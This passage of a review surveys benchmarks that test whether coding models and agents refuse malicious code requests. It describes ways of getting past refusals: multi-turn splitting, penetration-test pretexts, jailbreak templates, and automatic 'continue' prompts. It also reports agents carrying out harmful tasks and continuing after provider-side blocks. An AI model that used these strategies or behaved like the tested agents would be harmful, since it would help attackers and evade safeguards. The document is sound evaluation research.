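An attacker can split a malicious programming goal over several messages, each of which looks like an ordinary programming question. MOCHA, by Wahed and colleagues, includes multi-turn prompts that do this. Language models expanded its 387 seed phrases, which cover 13 categories of malware, into 1,821 single-message requests, 5,430 adversarial versions of those requests, and 3,601 conversations. The researchers checked samples by hand.

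The 20 models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are mostly from 2024. Average refusal rates ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% for closed models and from 2.5% to 49.0% for open ones. The gaps were widest in the conversations, reaching 54.1 percentage points for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. This suggests that single-message suites can greatly overstate how well a model resists a persistent user.

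Wahed and colleagues also fine-tuned models on most of MOCHA, and refusals rose by up to 36% on its test prompts and up to 32.4% on other teams' adversarial sets. The models kept their scores on two standard programming tests, but those tests contain nothing that resembles an attack, so they don't measure whether the models became too cautious about legitimate security work. CyberSecEval's borderline prompts are better suited to measuring that.

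The prompts in ASTRA, by Xu and colleagues, disguise malicious requests as part of a penetration test (an authorised attack on a client's own systems), a compliance audit or security research. The team mapped the concepts of software security and how they connect, and several language models working together wrote the prompts from this map. The 1,995 prompts cover 41 families of technique, and each prompt has a note explaining what makes it harmful. Xu and colleagues report attack success rates above 70% for security guidance and above 50% for code generation on systems that developers had strengthened against attack.

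The notes make ASTRA's labels easier to check than those of any other set in the review, but they don't solve a problem that ASTRA shares with CyberSecEval. Real penetration testers describe their work in the same terms as these prompts, and a model that sees only one message can't check who sent it.

| Suite | Year | Prompts | Harm categories | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
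| CyberSecEval (attack requests) | 2023 | 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 53% harmful responses |
| RMCBench | 2024 | 473 | 11 | 11 | 28.71% refused |
| MCGTest | 2024 | 406 | types of malware | 3 families | no main refusal figure |
| CySecBench | 2025 | 12,662 | 10 | 3 products | 17–88% attack success |
| MalwareBench | 2025 | 3,520, from 320 requests | 6 areas, 29 functions | 29 | 61% refused, 40% under attack |
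| MOCHA | 2025 | 10,852 | 13 | 20 | 2.5–54.5% refused |
| ASTRA | 2025 | 1,995 | 41 families | coding assistants | over 50% attack success |

None of these figures comes from a model released in 2026, and the most detailed ones, from RMCBench, are for small open models that developers have since replaced. The figures are better evidence of which kinds of request get past refusals than of how often a current model would comply. Young and Moody have tested 13 coding models, but their study is still unpublished.

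### Separating code from knowledge

The dedicated suites are also inconsistent in that many of their prompts ask for an explanation instead of a program. Unlike a ready-to-use program, an explanation takes skill to apply, and defenders, teachers and students regularly need explanations.

Mixing requests for harmful information with requests for malicious code distorts a refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the requests for information but only 30% of the requests for code. It would refuse 30% of the prompts in RMCBench, which all ask for code, and about 75% of those in AdvBench, where a quarter do. The 45-point difference comes entirely from the mix of prompts.

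Young and Moody built a prompt bank to separate requests for code from requests for knowledge. They took prompts from four existing sets and had five models from different companies label each one: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next. The majority label counted. The label depends on the form of the answer the user wants, so a request to "create" a plan for stealing data is a request for knowledge, despite its verb.

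| Source | Original prompts | Prompts classified | Requests for code | Requests for knowledge | Code prompts in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 473 | 0 | 473 |
| MalwareBench | 3,520 | 320 | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| CySecBench | 12,662 | 1,820 | 695 | 1,125 | 632 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 520 | 130 | 390 | 129 |
| Total | 17,175 | 3,133 | 1,618 | 1,515 | 1,554 |

From MalwareBench, the prompt bank uses only the 320 plain requests. From CySecBench, it keeps 695 of the original 12,662 prompts (5.5%). The first step was to remove duplicates and every prompt without a verb such as "write" or "implement". This verb filter may have dropped some genuine requests for code, so 695 is a minimum. Even so, CySecBench, the largest malicious-code set, is mainly a collection of questions about security. The bank also has a companion set of 388 knowledge prompts, all from AdvBench.

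Young and Moody measured how well the five models agreed with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of judges that agree, averaged over the prompts, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often each label occurs. Kappa was 0.876, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.862 to 0.888. Because the two labels are about equally common, Pₑ is close to 0.5, and this kappa means that pairs of judges gave the same label about 94% of the time.

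That figure leaves out 645 prompts, a fifth of the total, for which at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer. It also averages over very different sources. Kappa was 0.942 for AdvBench and 0.775 for CySecBench, whose prompts often use verbs such as "design" or "examine" that fit either label. For RMCBench it was −0.001, although the judges agreed almost perfectly. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and when nearly every label is the same, chance alone would produce nearly perfect agreement. The published kappa of 1.000 for MalwareBench is meaningless for the same reason. All five judges labelled all 320 prompts as code, so Pₑ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

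The bank has other weaknesses. No person checked the labels, so a mistake made by all five models would go unnoticed. Young and Moody state that every prompt got at least three matching votes, but in their breakdown, some prompts in a group of 98 got only two because other judges failed to answer. They excluded MalwareBench's adversarial versions to avoid confusing two effects, but kept all of RMCBench, including its 100 prompts with templates for getting past refusals. A refusal rate on the bank therefore mixes plain requests with a few adversarial ones.

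The bank paper leaves the question of whether models treat code and knowledge requests differently to the unpublished study. Young and Moody give one result from that study in their review. The 13 coding models refused almost all the knowledge requests but fewer of the code requests, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. If this result holds up, coding models refuse least often when the answers would be most immediately usable.

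However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of the request's form. AdvBench's knowledge prompts cover subjects such as terrorism and insider trading, while most of the code prompts concern malware and come from other sets. AdvBench is also the oldest of the four, and developers have had years to train models on it. Comparing AdvBench's 129 code prompts with its 388 knowledge prompts would remove some of these differences, but not the one in subject.

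### The review of thirteen prompt sets

Young and Moody's review is the widest survey of this kind of benchmark. They searched five academic databases in May 2026, followed the references in the papers they found, and collected about 370 records. Removing duplicates and reading titles and abstracts left 30 candidates, of which 13 met their three criteria. Each benchmark had to test coding models or code agents, be public or described in detail, and measure whether the model refuses to produce malicious programs.

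Nine of the thirteen benchmarks are AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the seven dedicated suites above. The others are RedCode, CIRCLE and JAWS-Bench, which run code or test models that can run it, and Scam2Prompt, whose requests look innocent.

Young and Moody's selection is less strict than their criteria suggest. It includes AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which were made for general chat models. They excluded AgentHarm, a test of agents that misuse tools, because its cybercrime part has only about ten prompts, but they included JailbreakBench for a category of about the same size. They also included all of CySecBench, although they classified most of the CySecBench prompts they labelled as requests for knowledge. They argue that their search found nearly everything, but they learned of ASTRA only when its lead author emailed them four days after the search ended. Their count of thirteen is reasonable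 for the well-known sets but is not complete.

To compare coverage, they merged the sets' harm taxonomies into 22 categories and estimated how many prompts each set has in each. Six categories appear in at least seven of the sets:

- trojans, backdoors and other tools for remote control
- theft of information
- attacks on networks
- spyware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types)
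- ransomware and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency
- phishing and theft of login details

Young and Moody point out that these are the kinds of attack that public reports describe best and that fit most easily into a one-sentence request. Four categories are thin:

| Category | Sets that cover it | Approximate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (the software built into a device) | ASTRA | 50 |
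| Hardware, including attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour | CySecBench, ASTRA | 400 and 40 |
| Embedded and internet-connected devices | CySecBench, ASTRA | 60 from ASTRA |
| Supply chain (tampering with components that other software relies on) | RedCode, ASTRA | 60 from ASTRA |

No set before ASTRA had a category for firmware. Five sets cover ways of keeping access to a machine after breaking in, but only as a small part of each set. Young and Moody believe that these neglected attacks are increasingly prominent in reports of real incidents, which would make the gaps more serious, but they give no incident data to support this.

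The map is only a rough guide, because Young and Moody assumed that a set's prompts were spread evenly across categories when it published no breakdown, and they did not read and reclassify the prompts themselves. The count of 400 hardware prompts from CySecBench is the least certain figure, because so few of that set's prompts ask for a program. Some gaps may not be worth filling. Young and Moody note that a firmware attack usually requires a copy of the device's software and special equipment, so a single chat request is a poor test of whether a model could help with one.

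Ten of the thirteen sets use only single messages, and MOCHA is the only one built on conversations. None combines a conversation with a template for getting past refusals, although attackers could easily use both at once. JAWS-Bench reuses the 182 requests from RMCBench's first two levels.

### Missing agreement figures and disputed access

The review's main criticism is that none of the thirteen papers reports Fleiss' kappa, or a similar measure of agreement between independent raters, for its refusal labels. This is true, and without such a measure a reader cannot tell how much a refusal rate depends on who or what did the labelling. Young and Moody also say that no set has human labels against which to check an automated judge. But two researchers labelled 269 replies for RMCBench, and Young and Moody themselves describe a similar check for MalwareBench. Bhatt and colleagues also published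 their judge's precision and recall.

Kappa, which measures agreement between readers, matters less for some benchmarks. RedCode and CIRCLE label many replies by recording what happened when the code ran, and Scam2Prompt checks generated web addresses against lists of known scams. These labels can be wrong, but kappa would not detect the errors.

The review recommends panels of judges from several companies, kappa with confidence intervals, and a test of real models alongside every prompt set. It cites Young and Moody's own prompt bank as an example of each, an overlap they disclose. The advice is sensible, but the bank's kappa of 0.876 measures agreement on whether a prompt asks for code, which is easier to judge than whether a reply amounts to a refusal. It is therefore not the figure they find missing elsewhere. They next plan to have the same five models label refusals for all thirteen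 sets. That study would show how far the models agree with one another, but it would need human labels to show whether they are right.

Young and Moody conclude that all thirteen sets are open to anyone and that none has a policy for removing dangerous material on request. They regard this as a gap in governance because some of the sets contain working malicious code or effective attacks. The two suites whose papers describe their release are open. Chen and colleagues put RMCBench's code and data in a public repository, and Bhatt and colleagues released CyberSecEval 2 under the permissive MIT licence.

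According to Young and Moody, researchers must request access to MOCHA's test portion on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and must ask MOCHA's authors for the training portion of 10,084 prompts. Young and Moody's two papers give different licences for CySecBench, Creative Commons in the review and MIT in the prompt-bank paper. It is worth checking the terms in a set's repository before reusing it.

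## Benchmarks that run the code

A reply can look like malicious code and do nothing, and suites whose judges only read the code, such as RMCBench, may miss this.

Running the code matters more for code agents, which are language models with tools to write, edit and run code over several steps. An agent can do harm without writing a harmful reply. For example, it might delete a company's backups and then report that the disk has more free space. A judge that reads only this message will find nothing wrong.

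### A test case from start to finish

Suppose the task is "Delete the shopping list." A benchmark could test it like this:

1. The author prepares a sandbox, usually a container, which behaves like a small separate computer. This one holds two files, a shopping list and a recipe.
2. The author deletes the list by hand and runs a checking script, which should report that the list is gone. The author then restores the list.
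3. The agent receives the task. It lists the files, sends a delete command and replies that it has finished.
4. The script enters the container and looks for the list.
5. The software discards the container, so the next test starts from a fresh copy.

The script records a success if the list is gone. Otherwise, it records a refusal if the agent declined and a failed attempt if it didn't.

The script's result can contradict the agent's reply. An agent may claim to have deleted a file after misspelling its name, or it may apologise and decline after running the command. But the script checks only for the outcomes its author anticipated. If the agent deletes the recipe along with the list, a script that checks only for the list will record an ordinary success.

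### RedCode

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,050 risky tasks that work this way. The tasks are based on 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file, stopping a running process or running a program with a security bug. Twelve scenarios came from earlier agent-safety tests and 13 from Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. GPT-4 and Mistral Large wrote variations, and the team read and ran them before keeping 30 per scenario.

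The team was then able to translate the Python code for 20 of the 25 scenarios into Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system. They also described each piece of code in plain English, once as a short summary and once step by step. Counting all three versions, there are 25 × 30 × 3 = 2,250 Python cases and 20 × 30 × 3 = 1,800 Bash cases.

Guo and colleagues tested 19 agents, each combining a model with an agent framework, the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. The frameworks were OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeAct and ReAct. They count 19 models, but there are fewer because CodeLlama's two sizes appear under more than one framework. The newest models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, date from 2024.

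The agents rejected few tasks. They most often rejected those involving the operating system and its files, and least often those involving buggy programs. They rejected plain-English requests less often than the equivalent code, and Bash less often than Python. OpenCodeInterpreter was the safest framework, which Guo and colleagues attribute to restrictions written into its software.

The low rejection rate for buggy programs is weak evidence of danger. RedCode records an "attack success" when an agent runs a user's program that has a bug such as a badly chosen random seed. Many users would want the agent to run the program and mention the bug, but the three possible outcomes do not include that response.

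A separate part, RedCode-Gen, has 160 prompts, 20 for each of eight groups of malware. Each prompt is an unfinished Python function with a description of what it should do. GPT-4 grades whether the finished code contains everything in the description, and VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, tests whether those products recognise the code as malware.

These two measures give very different results. With GPT-4 as the agent's model, the judge gave an accuracy of 66.9%, but the VirusTotal score was only 5.6%, the highest of any agent. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models' malware is still far less dangerous than malware written by people. But antivirus products are best at recognising known malware, so the low score may partly reflect how new the code was.

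### Abusing a code interpreter

CyberSecEval 2 asks models to misuse a code interpreter by breaking out of the sandbox, gaining higher privileges, attacking other systems, keeping access to a machine, and deceiving people. Bhatt and colleagues have a language model read the resulting code and decide whether it complies with the request, rather than running the code. This avoids the danger of live attacks, costs less, and lets others repeat the test easily.

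The models, tested in the spring of 2024, complied with 35% of the requests on average. This figure measures their willingness to help, and a script written to break out of a sandbox may not work. In one published request, the script must contain nothing malicious, so it isn't clear what would count as complying. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reused the prompts on Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. It treats refusal as a second layer of defence behind a secure sandbox, because refusals slow attackers down and can alert security staff.

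CIRCLE does run the code, in the interpreters that companies provide with their models. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, tested seven models from OpenAI and Google with prompts that use up a computer's processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty prompts ask for this directly. Another 60 describe a heavy computation, and each appears with 20 different harmless-sounding introductions, which brings the total to 60 + 60 × 20 = 1,260. GPT-4.1 sorts the results into six outcomes, two of which the table combines:

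| Model | Refused | Asked a question or offered a safer task | Wrong or oversimplified code | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 15.8% | 37.9% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 26.9% | 10.8% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 39.2% | 6.3% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
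| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

In the table, o4-mini refused most often but also completed the most tasks, so the refusal rate reveals little here. The timeouts are hard to compare because Google stops a run after 30 seconds and Chua found no documented limit for OpenAI. The paper also gives two different limits for its own test, three minutes and five minutes.

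It is also unclear how much harm a completed task does. The prompts stay within the usual limits of these interpreters, so a completed task is a heavy computation that the service could handle. One direct prompt only asks the model to encode and decode random numbers repeatedly for a set time, which a model has little reason to refuse.

Chua concludes that indirect wording weakens the models' defences, but the models had few defences even against direct prompts. GPT-4.1, for example, refused about six of all 1,260 prompts, so it refused at most six of the 60 direct ones. Chua also reports that models completed 25.0% of direct prompts and 16.0% of indirect ones, and that timeouts rose from 6.7% to 29.3% with indirect wording. These figures are for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. They can't be averages for all seven models, which completed 36% of all prompts on average, more than either reported rate.

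### JAWS-Bench

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, tested whether agents write malicious programs that run, and whether existing code in the workspace makes them more willing. Their suite, JAWS-Bench, has three kinds of workspace:

- Empty (182 tasks): the agent gets only a request, taken from RMCBench.
- Single file (100 tasks): the agent must fill a gap in a malicious file, also from RMCBench.
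- Several files (180 tasks): the agent must write a missing function in a malicious project. A model without the usual refusals wrote these projects, and the team checked them with two automated tools and by hand.

Judging has four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decides whether the agent complied and whether the result is harmful. Software then checks that the code is free of syntax errors, and another agent runs it in a container without permission to edit it. Each rate counts only the tasks that also passed every earlier stage:

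rate at a stage = tasks that passed this stage and all earlier ones ÷ all tasks

The averages below cover six models: GPT-4.1, o1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's averages for the empty workspace differ slightly (60.5% for compliance, for example) because they also include Llama 3 8B.

| Workspace | Agent complied | Result harmful | No syntax errors | Ran to the end |
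|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 56.2% | 54.3% | 49.6% | 28.1% |
| Single file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Several files | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

In an empty workspace, only about half of the harmful results ran, so judging the code without running it would count about twice as many successes. Agents also complied more often when the workspace already contained code. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests in the empty workspace and at least 97% in the other two. Saha and colleagues think the task looks like ordinary code completion once the workspace contains malicious code.

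The 4.3% for single files is due more to failed edits than to caution. In about half of these runs, the agent failed at least once to replace the marked gap, and in 11% it never replaced it. A better editing tool could raise the figure even if the model were no more willing to comply.

The last stage also doesn't test whether a program does harm. A program passes if it finishes without reporting an error, so one that does nothing would pass, while spyware that runs until someone stops it might not. RedCode's scripts check for the damage itself, which makes them a better test of harm where the damage is easy to specify.

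Saha and colleagues also tried a simple defence on the multi-file tasks, instructing the agent to check the request and the workspace for risks before starting. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of five models and barely changed for Qwen3. They tested this only on malicious tasks, so the results don't show how many legitimate tasks agents would refuse under the same instruction.

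### AgentHarm

Agents can also do harm with tools unrelated to programming. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains ten tasks for each of 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each of these 110 tasks comes in four versions, with or without full details and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440.

The tools are imitations. An agent that tries to send an email, for instance, gets a confirmation, but no email goes out. This makes the test safe, and running the public portion cost $1 to $4 with GPT-4o in 2024. But the imitations are easier to use than real tools, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent could do the same harm outside the test.

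Most scoring uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. An agent that passes some checks gets partial credit. The harm score is the average over all tasks, and a separate judge counts refusals.

| Model (2024) | Harm score | Refused | Harm score under attack | Refused under attack |
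|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% |

The attack wraps every task in the same template, which the team tuned mainly on one example. The attack hardly reduced the agents' competence. On the tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't refuse, it scored 81.9% under attack and 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, had found that attacks that prevent refusals in chat also tend to make answers worse. However, AgentHarm's tasks are fairly easy, so a moderate loss of skill may not lower the scores.

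Llama's low harm score also reflects weak tool use. Llama scored 38.6% on the harmless versions of the tasks, against 89.9% for GPT-4o, because Llama models often had trouble writing tool commands in the required format.

### Does putting a model in an agent raise compliance?

Saha and colleagues report that wrapping a model in an agent multiplies the attack success rate by 1.6. They compared seven models with and without the OpenHands framework, using only the 80 empty-workspace requests that contain openly malicious words. The 1.6 is the average of the seven models' ratios, which gives extra weight to models that had low success rates without the framework. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, a ratio of 1.4.

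Six models became more compliant with an agent, by a factor of 1.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.3 for Qwen3. GPT-4.1's compliance fell from 34% to 15% because the agent often asked the user a question, which the automated test couldn't answer. The rates with and without an agent may not cover the same prompts, since three of the seven rates without an agent aren't multiples of 1/80 and so can't come from all 80 requests.

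The bigger problem is that the agent did more than give the model access to tools. In the logs, the model refused, the framework automatically told it to continue, and the model then recast the request as an educational demonstration. A chat user who typed "continue" after a refusal might get the same result. To isolate the effect of the tools, Saha and colleagues would have had to send the same follow-up message to the model without an agent.

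RedCode-Gen and AgentHarm also compare the two settings, and each comparison has its own weakness:

| Suite | Measure | Without agent | With agent | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAWS-Bench (7 models) | attack success rate | 31% | 45% | automatic messages to continue |
| RedCode-Gen (9 models) | refusal rate | 43% | 30% | several attempts, with the judge's feedback |
| AgentHarm (4 models, no attack) | refusal rate | 88% | 77% | the requests themselves |

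In RedCode-Gen, refusals fell for all nine models, but GPT-3.5's drop from 87.5% to 30.6% accounts for half of the total change. AgentHarm's chat requests were similar but not identical to its agent tasks. Without an attack, all four models refused less often as agents than in chat. Under the attack template, Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent (91%) than in chat (73%), while the other three refused much less often as agents.

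A newer paper, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), found a smaller average effect when it tested three sets of harmful requests on models that accept images. Every model's rate of failing to refuse rose when it had tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points, or 17.7% in relative terms. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the lowest without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

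*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that an agent framework can raise or lower a model's rate of harmful answers, depending on the combination of the two. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model writes the prompts, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of requests on its own and to 60% inside either of two chemistry frameworks. But one of those frameworks, CACTUS, reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 56% to 36%. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 requests, though a change from 2% to 60% is too large to be due to chance.

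An agent setting therefore raises compliance in most comparisons, but the factor of 1.6 doesn't apply generally. The effect ranges from a large increase to a decrease, so a developer who changes the framework should test the whole system again.

The same paper shows why such a test can't rely on refusals. With direct requests, GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the time on its own and 8.7% inside a drug research framework, but its attack success rate also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. Replies that were neither refusals nor harmful answers replaced most of the lost refusals.

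*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what five models say in chat with the tools they choose to use. In some cases, models took the unsafe action for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal linked to refusal was weaker when they were choosing an action. Restoring this signal corrected only a minority of the unsafe actions in four models, mostly by stopping the action instead of replacing it with a safe one.

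### Agents in 2026

Commercial coding agents show the same gap between refusals and outcomes. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) tests several agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and scores them from records of their actions and changes in the sandbox. On the code tasks, the agents refused 44% of direct requests on average. When presented as part of ordinary software work, 74% of the requests led to an unsafe outcome. Part of this increase comes from the rewording, so it doesn't measure only what refusal rates miss.

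Refusals in agents may also come from outside the model. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well agents find security flaws, recorded refusals in 24 of 96 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 with Opus 5. All of these refusals came from a block on the provider's side, and some agents continued after it. In four of the 24 runs and seven of the 42, the agent still triggered the flaw it was looking for. The open-source agent OpenCode, running GPT and GLM models, had no refusals in 276 runs. Because the models differed too, this doesn't show that OpenCode itself is more permissive.

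Agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard also attempt most harmful tasks. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), most agent frameworks attempted about 95% or more of the tasks, whatever model they used. A task counted as attempted if the agent tried it in at least one of three runs, which raises the rate. The users' instructions were benign, so an attempt shows that the agent missed a danger, not that it obeyed a malicious user.

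The newest results are for coding agents that control robot arms. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, along with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. None refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the instruction was openly harmful, such as writing a prohibited slogan. Between 72% and 94% of episodes ended in an unsafe state.

GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 72% at low effort to 94% at high effort, which suggests that a more capable agent is more likely to finish a harmful job. The percentages appear to come from only about 35 episodes per setting. The 95% intervals are 56% to 84% at low effort and 81% to 98% at high effort, so the increase is likely but its size is uncertain.

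## Unsafe code written for ordinary requests

Someone who asks a model for a web page may never think about whether an attacker could break into it. Several benchmarks therefore give models ordinary programming requests and check the code for security weaknesses.

### Static and dynamic detection

Static analysis checks code, without running it, against rules that describe known dangerous patterns. Most rules correspond to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of weakness types that is also the source of some of RedCode's scenarios. Dynamic testing runs the program on an input that would exploit a weakness and checks what happens.

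Path traversal, or CWE-22, is a weakness that lets a visitor reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. Suppose a bakery's website shows a photo of whichever cake the visitor names, and the same server stores customers' orders. If the program simply joins the visitor's text to the name of the photo folder, a visitor could enter a path that leads out of the folder and to the orders.

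Imagine a static rule that flags any program joining a visitor's text to a folder name, and a dynamic test that asks for the order list and reports a weakness unless it gets an error message. They would treat six versions of the page like this:

| What the page does with the visitor's text | Secure? | Static rule | Dynamic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins it to the folder name | no | weakness | weakness |
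| Does the same through a function that the rule doesn't cover | no | **missed** | weakness |
| Checks it against a list of cakes, then joins it | yes | **false alarm** | no weakness |
| Blocks the order list but no other private file | no | weakness | **missed** |
| Finds the photo in a table, or shows a default cake | yes | no weakness | **false alarm** |
| Returns an error message every time | yes, but useless | no weakness | no weakness |

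The last page passes both checks. Only a functional test, which checks that the page shows cakes, would reject it.

Static analysis can miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) cites an early test of code from GitHub Copilot in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the same code found it in 74%.

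### CyberSecEval's insecure-code test

Besides its requests for help with cyberattacks, CyberSecEval contains a static test of ordinary coding. Bhatt and colleagues wrote a detector with 189 rules for 50 CWE weaknesses in eight programming languages, and used it twice:

1. The detector searches open-source code for insecure lines.
2. Each find becomes a prompt. In the autocomplete version, the model sees the ten lines before the insecure one and continues them. In the instruction version, a language model turns the surrounding code into a written request.
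3. The detector checks the tested model's reply, which passes if no rule matches.

Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, 30% of replies contained insecure code. The team labelled 50 replies per language by hand and found that the detector had 96% precision and 79% recall. The correction used earlier for the attack requests would raise the 30% to about 36%.

The best-known finding is that models with more coding ability suggested insecure code more often. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that models that are better at learning patterns from their training data also learn more of the insecure patterns.

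The test's design probably explains some of this result. A weak model that writes unusable code passes the security test because the code matches none of its rules. Bhatt and colleagues anticipated this and added a measure of code quality, but it is based on how closely a reply resembles the original open-source code. That code contains the insecure practice, so a model that reproduced it exactly would get the highest quality score and fail the security test.

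In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) reran CyberSecEval's own detector on 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable, and it flagged only 562. They attribute this to the samples being incomplete fragments with syntax errors and missing components.

### CWEval

CWEval was a response to these faults. It has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE weaknesses in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task is to write one function that does something risky, such as opening a file a user has named, but the prompt doesn't mention security. Each task comes with functional tests, a security test that runs the code, and at least two reference answers. One answer passes every test and another works but fails the security test, which proves that a secure solution exists and that the security test can catch the weakness.

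A reply gets full credit only if it passes both kinds of test. The testers collect n replies to a task, usually 100, and count the number b that pass both. They then estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts would be correct and secure:

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The published score is the average of the scores for each task, and it depends heavily on k. If 10 of 100 replies to a task are good, the score for that task is 10% at k = 1 and 99.9% at k = 50. The score at k = 1 is the relevant one for a developer who accepts the first reply. Someone with fifty replies would still have to work out which one is secure.

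Peng and colleagues tested nine models from 2024. On a single attempt, GPT-4o wrote working code 81% of the time and code that was both working and secure 50% of the time. Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised the rate of working and secure code from 43% to 47% for Claude 3.5 Haiku but lowered it from 40% to 37% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Peng and colleagues' most useful result concerns SafeCoder, a training method meant to make models write safer code. Its developers had tested function and security on separate benchmarks and found that security improved while function did not suffer. On CWEval, a small Code Llama model trained with SafeCoder wrote working code 15% of the time, compared with 31% for the original, and its joint score for function and security fell from 14% to 7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether. Separate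 benchmarks can't detect this because the tasks that test function rarely involve such code.

### Newer models on CWEval

The latest CWEval results, from October 2026, cover 32 models and 380,800 programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven model families through three generations each. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first generation did.

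None of them closed the gap between working code and secure code. Among the newest flagship models, it ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a single attempt. The gap alone can hide improvement. Gemini's narrowed by only 3 points over two generations, but its joint score rose from 38% to about 66%, and the share of its working programs that were insecure fell from 45% to 30%. Bhatt and colleagues saw the opposite trend in 2023, but with far fewer models and a weaker test.

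Progress isn't steady. OpenAI's gap shrank from about 31 points with GPT-4o to 10 with GPT-5, then widened slightly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the newest models also write weaknesses that their predecessors avoided. In one task, the older models search for text literally, while the newest treat the user's search term as a pattern, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match. Nearly every model still writes code that copies a user's text into logs and web headers without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries.

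Smaller, cheaper models often write code that is as secure as the flagship models' code. Of 22 comparisons between models in the same family, 13 showed no significant difference, and the smaller model did worse in eight of the other nine.

The programming language also affects the score. On tasks that verify a digital signature, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of working Python programs. This difference comes more from the libraries than from the models, because the Python library won't run until the programmer names the signing algorithm, so nearly every Python program does.

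*MACGen* (2026) points out that each CWEval task checks for only one way of triggering the weakness being tested, so a program that passes may still be vulnerable in other ways.

### BaxBench and SecRepoBench

*BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) tests whether models can write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers requests from strangers, rather than a single function. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 development frameworks in six programming languages, for 392 tasks. The benchmark runs functional tests on each application, then attacks it with exploits written by experts.

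The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote a correct backend for 62% of tasks. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of the correct programs. Models did worse in less popular frameworks.

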